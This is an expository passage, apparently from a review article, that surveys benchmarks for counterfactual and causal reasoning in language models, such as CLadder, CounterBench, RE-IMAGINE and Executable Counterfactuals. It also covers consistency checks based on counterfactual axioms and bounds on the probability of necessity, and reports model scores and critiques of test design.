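Later papers do not all assign question types to the same levels. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) places collider bias at level 1, and explaining away and the effect of treatment on the treated at level 2. Two papers' scores for "counterfactual" questions on CLadder may therefore cover different question types, which is worth checking before comparing them.

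### Invented words and implausible causes

A model might answer the question about degrees and salaries from general knowledge, without using the percentages. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote several variants of the questions. In the "hard" variant, the graph stays the same but the strengths of the causes are mostly counterintuitive. In the anti-commonsense variant, an unrelated variable replaces either the cause or the effect, so a question might be about how ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. The nonsense variant replaces every name with a random four-letter word, as in "zory affects gwet". The main dataset is an even mix of the variants.

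If a model scores much lower on the nonsense and anti-commonsense questions, it was probably relying on what it knew about the world. Equal scores rule out that kind of recall, but a model could also get them by learning the patterns in the wording and numbers, which are the same in every variant.

### CounterBench: longer chains without probabilities

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, focuses on counterfactual questions. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions use only deterministic rules, so answering them requires logic but no arithmetic. All the events have invented names such as "Ziklo".

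| Type | Questions | What the solver has to suppose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 250 | One event did not happen |
| Joint | 250 | Two or more events did not happen |
| Nested | 250 | One event did not happen and, on that assumption, neither did another |
| Conditional | 250 | One event did not happen, given that somebody observed another |
| Backdoor | 200 | One event did not happen, where an earlier event affects both it and the outcome |

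In the published template for nested questions, the second supposition simply fixes another event, so the solver can treat it like a joint question.

One joint question has nine events, the most in the test. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog occurs exactly when Druk does not, and it causes Skrim. Zimb occurs if there is Skrim or Druk, and it leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox. The solver has to decide whether there would be Wrox without Nuv and Splee. The solution takes one event at a time:

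1. Without Nuv, there is no Druk.
2. Without Druk, Plog occurs, and so does Skrim.
3. Skrim is enough for Zimb, so Yurd and Wrox follow.

The answer is "yes". Splee is a distraction, since it affects nothing else. Nuv doesn't matter either, because with Nuv there would be Druk, which is also enough for Zimb. A solver who assumes that removing the first event in a chain removes the last one will answer incorrectly. In one response that Chen, Singh and colleagues print, a model listed the events correctly but overlooked the "not" in front of Druk and concluded that Wrox would not occur.

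The prompt has to rule out causes it does not mention, since otherwise Wrox might occur for some unknown reason. Both CounterBench and CLadder do this with an opening instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no other factors.

Half the answers are "yes" and half are "no" within each type and each level of difficulty. The level depends on the number of events, from five to nine. A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets exactly 50%. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five types when it had no special instructions.

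Chen, Singh and colleagues also checked whether people could answer the questions. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference worked through practice examples and agreed on how to read the questions. They then answered 200 randomly chosen ones in four hours and got an average of 97.75% right. Their accuracy suggests that the questions are clear and the answer key is sound, at least for readers who have learned the conventions.

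Many of the questions can be answered without abduction, though, so they are not counterfactual in the strict sense. In the example above, every event follows from the supposition that Nuv did not occur. A deterministic counterfactual that Chen, Singh and colleagues reprint from CLadder has the same limitation. In that question, blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, the candle has wax, and the solver must decide whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. Backdoor questions can be more demanding. If V1 causes X and X occurred, V1 must have occurred too, and the solver may need that fact to work out what would have happened without X.

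### CausalARC: grid puzzles instead of prose

*CausalARC* (Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, 2025) applies the same approach to visual puzzles. Its format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In CausalARC, a structural causal model produces the grids.

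For example, suppose each cell in the bottom row is red exactly when the cell above it is blue. The tester can show a few grids that follow this rule, then ask what a particular grid would have looked like if its top-left cell had been blue. The answer is another grid, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a yes-or-no question. The solver also has to work out the rule from the examples, whereas CLadder and CounterBench state their rules in the prompt.

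CausalARC samples its tasks at random so that models cannot have memorised them. Clarke and colleagues report that Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli were concerned about leaked benchmarks and noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini answered in the style of CLadder unprompted. This suggested that the model had seen CLadder in training.

### Scores on CLadder

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Jin and colleagues raised this to 70.4% with a prompting method called CausalCoT, which has the model draw the graph, identify the type of question, write the formula, collect the numbers and then calculate. With CausalCoT, GPT-4 scored 83.4% at level 1, 67.5% at level 2 and 62.1% at level 3. Its accuracy was about the same on sensible, nonsense and anti-commonsense questions.

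Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. In 2025, Vamosi and Forkert tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each. Qwen3 scored 84.2% overall and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%, but their scores at level 3 were only 71.5% and 67.9%. When the two models debated the questions they disagreed on, their scores rose to 89.4% and 87.5%. Three trained graduate students in an earlier study scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

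In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues published scores for newer models on 9,866 questions they had generated with the CLadder program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two OpenAI models, with reasoning off or set to medium. It uses the same levels as Jin and colleagues.

| Type | Level | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, medium | GPT-5.6 Sol, off | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
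| Marginal distribution | 1 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 1 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 1 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Average treatment effect | 2 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Collider bias | 2 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 3 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 3 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
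| Natural indirect effect | 3 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 3 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| **All questions** | | **81.4** | **94.7** | **84.4** | **93.5** |

Reasoning helped most on questions about correlations, deterministic counterfactuals and, for GPT-5.5, collider bias. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 30% of the collider bias questions wrong with or without reasoning. The figures for backdoor adjustment are imprecise because there were only 74 such questions.

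The choice of levels slightly changes the scores. With Jin and colleagues' levels, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores about 98% at level 2 and 91% at level 3. With Clarke and colleagues' levels, the same answers score about 95% and 92%, which narrows the gap from about 7 points to about 3.

The mix of questions matters more, at least for weaker models. Jin and colleagues reported a score of 62.0% for GPT-4, while Clarke and colleagues measured 71.0% for the June 2023 version, using a set with far fewer questions about backdoor adjustment. GPT-4 scored only 37.8% on those questions. With the ten question types weighted as in the original dataset, GPT-4 would score about 66%, and GPT-5.5's score with reasoning would hardly change. Clarke and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on four of the original variants, and it scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on each, including the nonsense and anti-commonsense questions.

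By these figures, the best models now match the graduate students. But Clarke and colleagues doubt that the scores reflect causal reasoning, because they found shortcuts in the questions CLadder generates.

### CoIn and the scores on CounterBench

Chen, Singh and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on CounterBench and found that, without special instructions, most did no better than guessing. CausalCoT helped some models. Of the errors that remained, 86% were in the inference itself. The models had usually read the causal graph correctly but made mistakes in following it.

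They therefore designed a prompting method called CoIn, short for "counterfactual inference". It has five phases:

1. Extraction: list the causal relationships and the events whose values the question gives.
2. Abduction: infer what else must have been true, given the observations.
3. Intervention: replace the rule for each event that the question changes with a fixed value.
4. Forward inference: find an event whose causes all have known values, compute it, and repeat until the outcome is known.
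5. Backtracking: go back through the events and check that each value agrees with its rule.

The middle three phases are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. The prompt also includes worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models.

| Model | No special instructions | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
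| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

With CoIn, GPT-4o correctly answered every basic question but only 76.5% of the backdoor questions, and the other strong models also did worst on that type. On a different test, CLadder, CoIn raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 models on counterfactual questions from 64.2% to 79.0%.

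CoIn's published sample prompt, however, specifies which event is the cause and which is the outcome, so the model does not have to identify them. Its worked example is also faulty. In it, pexu causes kraz, and hwax requires pexu without kraz, so hwax can never occur, yet the example begins with somebody observing it. The large gains suggest that having a procedure to follow helped the models even though the demonstration was flawed.

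Newer models seem to need such help less on other counterfactual questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces *WhatIfBench*, a benchmark that is difficult for current models, but CoIn improved GPT-5.5's score on it by only 1.35 points.

One would therefore expect GPT-5.5 to do well on CounterBench without any special prompt. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite when they ran all 1,200 questions with what they call a one-word prompt:

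| Model | Reasoning off | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.3% | 52.1% |

The margin of error is 2.8 points, so none of these scores is distinguishable from guessing. GPT-4o's score is close to the 52.8% that Chen, Singh and colleagues measured without special instructions, which makes a simple mistake in running the test less likely. But GPT-4o reached 89.4% with CoIn. GPT-5.5, a much later model, scores 94.7% on CLadder, whose questions require probabilities as well as logic, yet its extra reasoning made no measurable difference on CounterBench.

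## Changing the premises of familiar problems

CLadder and CounterBench describe invented worlds, so a low score on them could have many causes. Another method starts from a problem the model already solves. The tester changes only one assumption and compares the model's accuracy on the two versions. A sharp drop suggests the model was relying on something specific to the familiar version.

### Addition in base 9

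In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied this method to 11 tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in the usual base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column that reaches nine carries over. Anyone who understands carrying can work out both. In other tasks, the models had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

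A model might get 27 + 62 wrong because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a "counterfactual comprehension check", a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed assumption. For arithmetic, they asked which whole number follows a given one. In base 9, 20 follows 18. A model that answers 20 has applied the new base, so if it still gets the sum wrong, the problem is in the addition. If it answers 19, a wrong sum is little evidence of how well it can add in base 9.

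The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, in versions from early 2023. They did substantially worse on the altered tasks, with or without a prompt to think step by step. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding does not explain its lower scores. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

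However, the models usually performed above chance on the altered tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

Vashishtha and colleagues class base-9 addition as an intervention, do(base = 9), rather than a counterfactual, because there are no hidden variables to infer. The task tests whether a model can still apply a skill when the rules change.

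### RE-IMAGINE: altering a question through code

Writing altered problems by hand is slow. The RE-IMAGINE system of Xu and colleagues automates the work in four steps:

1. Turn the question into a short program that computes its answer.
2. Alter the program.
3. Have a language model describe the alteration in plain English, and add the description to the question.
4. Run the altered program to get the new answer.

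To check the third step, GPT-4o turns the altered question back into code, and the system keeps the question only if that code gives the right answer. Xu and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and still found that up to 6.7% of the questions were invalid, depending on the type of alteration.

Suppose that in the original question, a woman collects 20 eggs, eats 3, bakes 5 into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns (20 − 3 − 5) × 2 = $24. The table shows how five of RE-IMAGINE's alterations could change this question.

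| Alteration | Example | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| SampleValues | The question says 30 eggs instead of 20. | $44 |
| UselessInfo | "Suppose the muffins need twice as many spoons of sugar as eggs." | $24 |
| AddDependence | "Suppose the muffins need 2 eggs for a glaze in addition to the 5." | $20 |
| InsertConditional | "Suppose she bakes muffins only if she collects more than 25 eggs." | $34 |
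| CounterFactual | "Assume she uses 8 eggs in the muffins instead of 5." | $18 |

A sixth alteration, Bi-CounterFactual, produces the yes-or-no questions for N-IR and S-IR.

Most models scored about 95% on the original GSM8K questions. UselessInfo did little harm, especially to the larger models. SampleValues lowered nearly every model's accuracy by about 10%, even though the steps of the solution stayed the same. AddDependence, InsertConditional and CounterFactual, which all change information already given in the question, lowered accuracy more. OpenAI's o1-preview lost less accuracy than the other models. Combining SampleValues with another alteration lowered scores further.

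Xu and colleagues found similar patterns on other benchmarks. On CLadder, changing one of the stated probabilities reduced accuracy by about 20%. On CruxEval, they made the same kinds of change either in the code itself or as an edit listed after the original code. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell more when models had to apply the edit themselves.

Models did much better on altered GSM8K questions when the prompt contained worked examples that paired original questions with altered versions. But that prompt also included the original version of the test question and its answer, which may also have helped.

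### Executable Counterfactuals: programs with a hidden value

RE-IMAGINE's numerical questions state every number the solver needs. Vashishtha and colleagues designed *Executable Counterfactuals* to require abduction as well. Their questions are about short programs with at least one hidden input. Here is a simpler program of the same kind, where r is a positive whole number:

```
def f(x, r):
    if r >= 5:
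        return x + r
    return x * r
```

The counterfactual question says that the program returned 12 when x was 4, but does not reveal r. It then asks what the program could have returned if x had been 6 and r had stayed the same. The solver needs all three of Pearl's steps:

1. Abduction: if r is at least 5, then 4 + r = 12 and r = 8. If r is less than 5, then 4 × r = 12 and r = 3. Both values are possible.
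2. Action: change x to 6.
3. Prediction: the program would have returned 6 + 8 = 14 or 6 × 3 = 18.

The interventional question uses the same program but gives the value of r as 3. The solver can put 6 and 3 into the program and get 18 without using the earlier result of 12.

A computer can find the correct answers by running the program. Vashishtha and colleagues score replies by exact match, which requires every correct answer and no wrong ones, and by F1, which gives partial credit. A model that answers only "18" to the counterfactual question gets 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1.

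In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues reported that accuracy was 25–40% lower on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones, even for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows percentage exact-match scores on the counterfactual questions. QwQ-32B and o4-mini are reasoning models.

| Model | Short if-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden values | While loops |
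|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Vashishtha and colleagues also write that reasoning models such as o4-mini are nearly perfect on interventional questions about code but get less than half of the counterfactual ones right. These scores support that claim only for programs with three hidden values.

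Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a counterfactual question can have several correct answers while its interventional version has one. On short programs, o4-mini had an F1 of 91.1 but an exact-match score of 76.2, so it often found some of the answers but not all.

The word problems in the same study avoid this difficulty. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an undisclosed service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the solver has to find the price of eleven. The discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fee must be $0.50 per tray, and eleven trays would cost $648.78. The interventional version states the fee. Each version has one answer, but models still did worse when they had to infer the fee:

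| Model | Value revealed | Value hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% | 24.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1% | 82.2% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7% | 73.1% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 39.0% | 21.4 points |

To find out why models failed on the programs, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning for planning and execution. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not plan better. Some responses assumed a value for r, and others tried one value after another. Both count as poor planning under the grading instructions. But trying values in turn can work, as it would for the program above, so a low planning grade does not always mean the method was wrong.

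Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on short if-else programs. Reinforcement learning generalized to other kinds of programs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model still scored only 8.1% on while loops. They attribute many of its remaining errors to mistakes in calculation.

### The step at which models fail

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the task into four stages and tested each separately. In their running example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The question is what the student would have scored with tutoring.

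1. Identify the variables. Tutoring is the cause, the exam score is the outcome and family income is a background factor. Study time is a mediator, meaning that tutoring affects the score partly by changing it.
2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Find the variable that the question changes, and its new value. Here the student now has tutoring.
4. Work out the new mediator and outcome. The student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85.

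Yang and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to all earlier stages before each new one, so an early mistake could not cause a later one. They used 11 existing datasets, including Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems and others involving text, code and images.

Models did well at drawing the graph, with F1 scores mostly above 90%, and were generally good at finding the changed variable. They had more trouble with the first and last stages. The table gives F1 scores for three of the seven models, averaged across the 11 datasets, weighting each equally.

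| Model | Stage 1: cause | Stage 1: mediator | Stage 1: outcome | Stage 4: new mediator | Stage 4: new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 74 | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 59 | 68 | 66 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77 | 72 | 78 | 56 | 49 |

The weak point differs between models. Llama 4 Scout identified the original outcome about as well as GPT-5 but was much worse at working out the new outcome. GPT-5's lowest average score was for identifying the mediator in the original case. All three models did better on text than on code or images.

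Some errors with mediators may be matters of opinion. In one item, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. Yang and colleagues treat "overexertion" as a mistake caused by overthinking, but many readers would accept that answer.

Their four stages also leave out abduction, so the results don't conflict with Vashishtha and colleagues' finding that models often fail at that step.

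Yang and colleagues improved the final answers by giving models tools for identifying variables and prompting them to reason in steps. On four datasets, the combination raised GPT-5's F1 for the new outcome by 5.3 to 9.2 points. Most of the gain came from the prompting.

### Programming rules that contradict training

A changed premise can also contradict something the model has seen many times in training. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for running them, and asked them to work out the final value of each variable.

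One altered version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. The other kept the usual operations but wrote them with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script. To check comprehension, the models had to match rules with descriptions in multiple-choice questions, and most did so almost perfectly.

The table shows the percentage of short programs for which each model got the final values right. All except Llama 3.3 are reasoning models, and Llama was prompted to think step by step.

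| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Scores also depended on how the rules were written. These scores are for a notation with relatively broad rules. When Thimmaiah and colleagues used a notation that breaks each operation into smaller steps, QwQ-32B scored only 7% with swapped meanings, while o3-mini's score rose to 63%.

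Even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 69% right on long, computer-generated programs (typically about 800 lines) with ordinary rules, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. On short programs, no model listed every execution step correctly more than 35% of the time.

### Harder, rarer or contradictory?

The main objection to all these tests is that an altered problem may simply be harder than the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility even in their arithmetic task. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer than in base 10.

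To control for length, Xu and colleagues compared original and altered GSM8K questions that take the same number of steps, and found that models still did worse on the altered ones. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was much lower on three-step questions with a revised premise than on original questions with seven steps. This is good evidence that length is not the main cause. But the step count includes only calculations, and models must also work out which earlier statement the new sentence replaces. The prompt also warned that the question might be a trick and told models to look for irrelevant information, which could have led some to dismiss a genuine change.

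A stronger control keeps the calculation the same, so harder arithmetic cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues rewrote their programs to match the altered rules. For example, if "+" and "−" swap meanings, "7 + 2" becomes "7 − 2" and the result is still 9.

Testers also need to compare the same problems before and after the change. Not every alteration can be applied to every question, and the questions that can be altered may be unusually hard already. On CruxEval, Xu and colleagues found that models did worse than average on functions containing text strings even before any alteration. Comparing the altered functions with the whole benchmark would have exaggerated the drop in accuracy, but accuracy still fell when they compared the same functions before and after the change.

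*Executable Counterfactuals* also uses matched pairs, but the counterfactual version takes more work because the solver must first find the hidden value. The gap between the versions measures how much accuracy models lose when abduction is added, including any mistakes in the extra arithmetic, so it does not prove that models are unable to do abduction. A tester could separate arithmetic mistakes from failures of abduction by adding a third version that reveals the hidden value but requires a similar amount of extra calculation.

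Models may instead do worse because the changed premises are rare, and there is good evidence for this. Wu and colleagues found that models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, since base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one. GPT-4 also did better with a popular alternative guitar tuning than with less common ones.

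Whether the rarity of a test's conditions is an objection to the test depends on the claim being tested. A large drop in accuracy in an uncommon base is evidence against the claim that a model has learned a general method of addition. But it does not show that the model cannot reason from a changed premise, because the model may only need more practice or more time. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had to answer quickly.

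The programming tests help to show whether models struggle because symbols are rare or because their meanings conflict with training. The Caucasian Albanian characters are rare and have no familiar meaning to override, whereas the swapped rules give the common symbol "+" a different meaning. If rarity were the main problem, the unfamiliar characters should have caused larger losses than the swaps. They did so only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a small margin. For the other models in the table, swapping familiar meanings caused larger losses, even though the unfamiliar characters also made the prompts longer.

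A follow-up study seems at first to contradict this. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, unfamiliar symbols reduced accuracy by a median of 32 points, compared with 19 for swapped meanings.

But the swap hardly affects most of these questions. The programs contain five kinds of error, such as using a variable before declaring it, and only division by zero directly involves a symbol with a new meaning. Those programs make up a sixth of the test, so a model that used the ordinary meanings throughout might lose only about 17 points. Unlike the swap, the unfamiliar symbols also replaced words such as "break" and "continue", which are involved in two of the other errors. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1,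 one of the strongest models in the study, scored 99% with ordinary symbols and 98% with unfamiliar ones, but 77% with swapped meanings.

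## Testing whether answers fit together without an answer key

Most of the tests so far require a known right answer, which nobody can work out for most real events. But a tester can ask a language model several related questions and check whether a single causal model could have produced all the answers. If none could, at least one answer must be wrong, although the check does not identify which.

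### The axioms of counterfactuals

Galles and Pearl set out three properties of counterfactuals in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). Y_x(u) is the value Y would have in case u if somebody set X to x, and Y_xw(u) is its value if somebody also set a variable W to w. Each property concerns a single case, so a tester has to ask all the related questions about the same case, such as one evening or one patient.

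Suppose that smoke can trip a sensor and the sensor can set off an alarm. Effectiveness means that a variable forced to a value has that value, whatever else somebody changes:

X_xw(u) = x

To test whether a model accepts a counterfactual premise, we can ask whether a smoke sensor would have been on if somebody had forced it on, and whether it would have been on if somebody had forced it off. The correct answers are "yes" and "no". A model that answers "no" to the first question because there was no smoke has rejected the premise.

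Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else:

If W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u)

Suppose a model answers that smoke would have tripped the sensor. The tester then asks whether the alarm would have sounded if there had been smoke, and whether it would have sounded if there had been smoke and somebody had also tripped the sensor. The two answers have to match, and the tester can check this without knowing what the alarm would have done.

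Reversibility matters when two variables affect each other:

If Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y

Suppose a heater warms a room and a thermostat adjusts the heater. If a model answers that the room would settle at 20 °C with the heater fixed at half power, and that the thermostat would choose half power with the room held at 20 °C, it must also answer that the room settles at 20 °C when nobody interferes. Y and W, here the room's temperature and the heater's power, must be different variables. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) found that earlier versions of the axioms omitted this condition.

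Reversibility also requires the system to have only one possible outcome. Halpern points out in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* that some systems with feedback have several outcomes or none. If two friends will each go to a party exactly when the other does, they could both go or both stay home, so reversibility fails. In systems without feedback, reversibility follows from composition, so a tester doesn't need to test it separately.

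Halpern's full list also includes more obvious rules, such as that a variable has exactly one value in each case. For systems without feedback, he adds that effects cannot run in a circle. For example, if smoke affects the sensor and the sensor affects the alarm, the alarm cannot affect the smoke.

The axioms are sound, meaning they hold in every causal model of the relevant kind, so answers that break one cannot all be right. They are also complete, so if no contradiction follows from a set of answers, some causal model could have produced them. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that this result requires each variable to have finitely many possible values. In practice, a tester checks only a sample of questions, and a contradiction may appear only when several answers are combined.

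*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a more demanding check, which compares changes made one at a time with the same changes made together. A tester could ask a model to suppose that the sensor had been on, then that the alarm's battery had also been flat, and compare the final answer with its answer to a question that makes both suppositions at once. According to the same paper, passing such tests is not evidence of causal validity. For example, a model that treats the sensor as a dummy can still satisfy every axiom.

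### Bounds on the probability of necessity

The axioms also constrain probabilities, for instance by putting bounds on the probability of necessity (PN). Among cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, PN is the share in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.

Suppose a tester asks a language model about a drug (x) and headaches (y), and gets these answers:

- 30% of patients took the drug and had a headache, so P(x, y) = 0.3.
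- 40% of patients had a headache, so P(y) = 0.4.
- If nobody had taken the drug, 20% would have had a headache, so P(y | do(x′)) = 0.2.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 40 had headaches, and 30 of those 40 had taken the drug. If nobody had taken it, only 20 patients would have had a headache. By composition, those 20 include the 10 who had headaches without taking the drug, because nothing would have changed for them. So at most 10 of the 30 who had headaches after taking the drug would still have had one without it. The other 20 or more would not, so the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 20/30, or about 0.67.

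If the model also answers that PN is 0.4, its answers are incoherent. A PN of 0.4 means that 18 of the 30 would have had a headache anyway. With the 10 who did not take the drug, that makes at least 28 headaches, but the model's earlier answer was 20. These answers are invented for illustration.

The general bounds are:

max(0, [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y))

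The fraction on the left is the formula that González and Nori used for PN itself. It gives the exact value only if the cause never prevents the effect. Otherwise, some patients who took the drug and had no headache might have had one without it. These patients would account for some of the 10 remaining headaches, which would raise PN.

The upper bound depends on how many such patients there could be. If 50 of the 100 patients took the drug, 20 of them had no headache, and PN could be as high as 1. If only 35 took it, 5 of them had no headache, so at least 5 of the 10 remaining headaches would have to be among the 30 patients. PN could then be at most 25/30, or about 0.83.

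A violation can matter in practice. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* starts from the legal standard that a plaintiff should win if the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the harm. In the headache example, the plaintiff would lose with the model's PN of 0.4 but win with the PN of at least 0.67 implied by its other three answers.

Testers should allow for rounding, because small changes in the answers can move the bounds a lot. If the model had answered 25% instead of 20% to the question about nobody taking the drug, the lower bound would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.5. A lower bound above 1 shows that the first three answers conflict. An answer of 5%, for example, would give a bound of 1.17. That answer is too low because the 10 patients who had headaches without the drug already make up 10% of the total.

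Extra assumptions can narrow the range to a single value. Galhotra and Halpern (2024) do this in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* by assuming that how a variable would respond to one setting of its causes is independent of how it would respond to another. Under this assumption, PN is 0.8 in the version of the example where 50 patients took the drug, if nothing else affects both taking the drug and having a headache. This is because whether a patient had a headache with the drug does not change the 20% chance of one without it. Galhotra and Halpern caution that the assumption fails if a hidden factor affects both responses, as a tendency to get headaches might. A tester who has not stated such an assumption should therefore accept any answer within the bounds.

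Chen and colleagues' *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* includes a task on these bounds, but in that task models calculate the bounds from given data. Checking a model's own estimates against each other is a different test because it does not require knowing the true probabilities.

### Asking, changing and changing back

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues published a consistency test called double counterfactual consistency (DCC). The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The score is the share of questions for which the first and last answers match. This tests the composition axiom, since forcing a premise back to its original value should leave the original answer unchanged.

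In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold 5 more smart TVs without changing the total, which left 20 OLED sets. Finally, it removed the promotion and got 25 again, so it passed.

Phi-4 failed on a question about a child's toys. The child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. Phi-4 correctly answered that there were 14 balls, and that there would be 22 if the total were 70. To undo the change, it set the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, which gave 16 balls instead of the original 14.

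Phi-4's calculations were correct for all three questions it had written, but it made a mistake in writing the last question. Qwen3 8B made a similar mistake in another printed example, about bottles of sunscreen, when it restored the original rate of use but doubled the size of the bottles. A low DCC score may therefore mean that a model is bad at writing a reversal, even if it can answer counterfactual questions written by somebody else. A tester could separate the two skills by writing both changes in advance.

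The test also may not catch a wrong middle answer. Lin and colleagues argue that the last answer depends on the middle one being correct, but in the television example, Phi-4 calculated the last answer from the original figures without using its middle answer of 20. If it had answered 30 instead, it could still have passed.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, two each from the Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) and Phi (Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 Mini) families. They compared DCC with a strict form of accuracy, in which the model answers each question twice and gets credit only if both answers agree and are correct. Accuracy was higher than DCC for most models on GSM8K, but DCC was generally higher on CruxEval. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both were low for every model.

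Lin and colleagues suggest that models have memorised much of GSM8K, which would raise accuracy without improving consistency. Mistakes in reversing the changes could produce the same pattern. The scoring may also have lowered the results on MATH, because it compares answers as text and can treat the same number written in two ways as different answers. The results don't show how larger models would do.

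### Using consistency to choose answers

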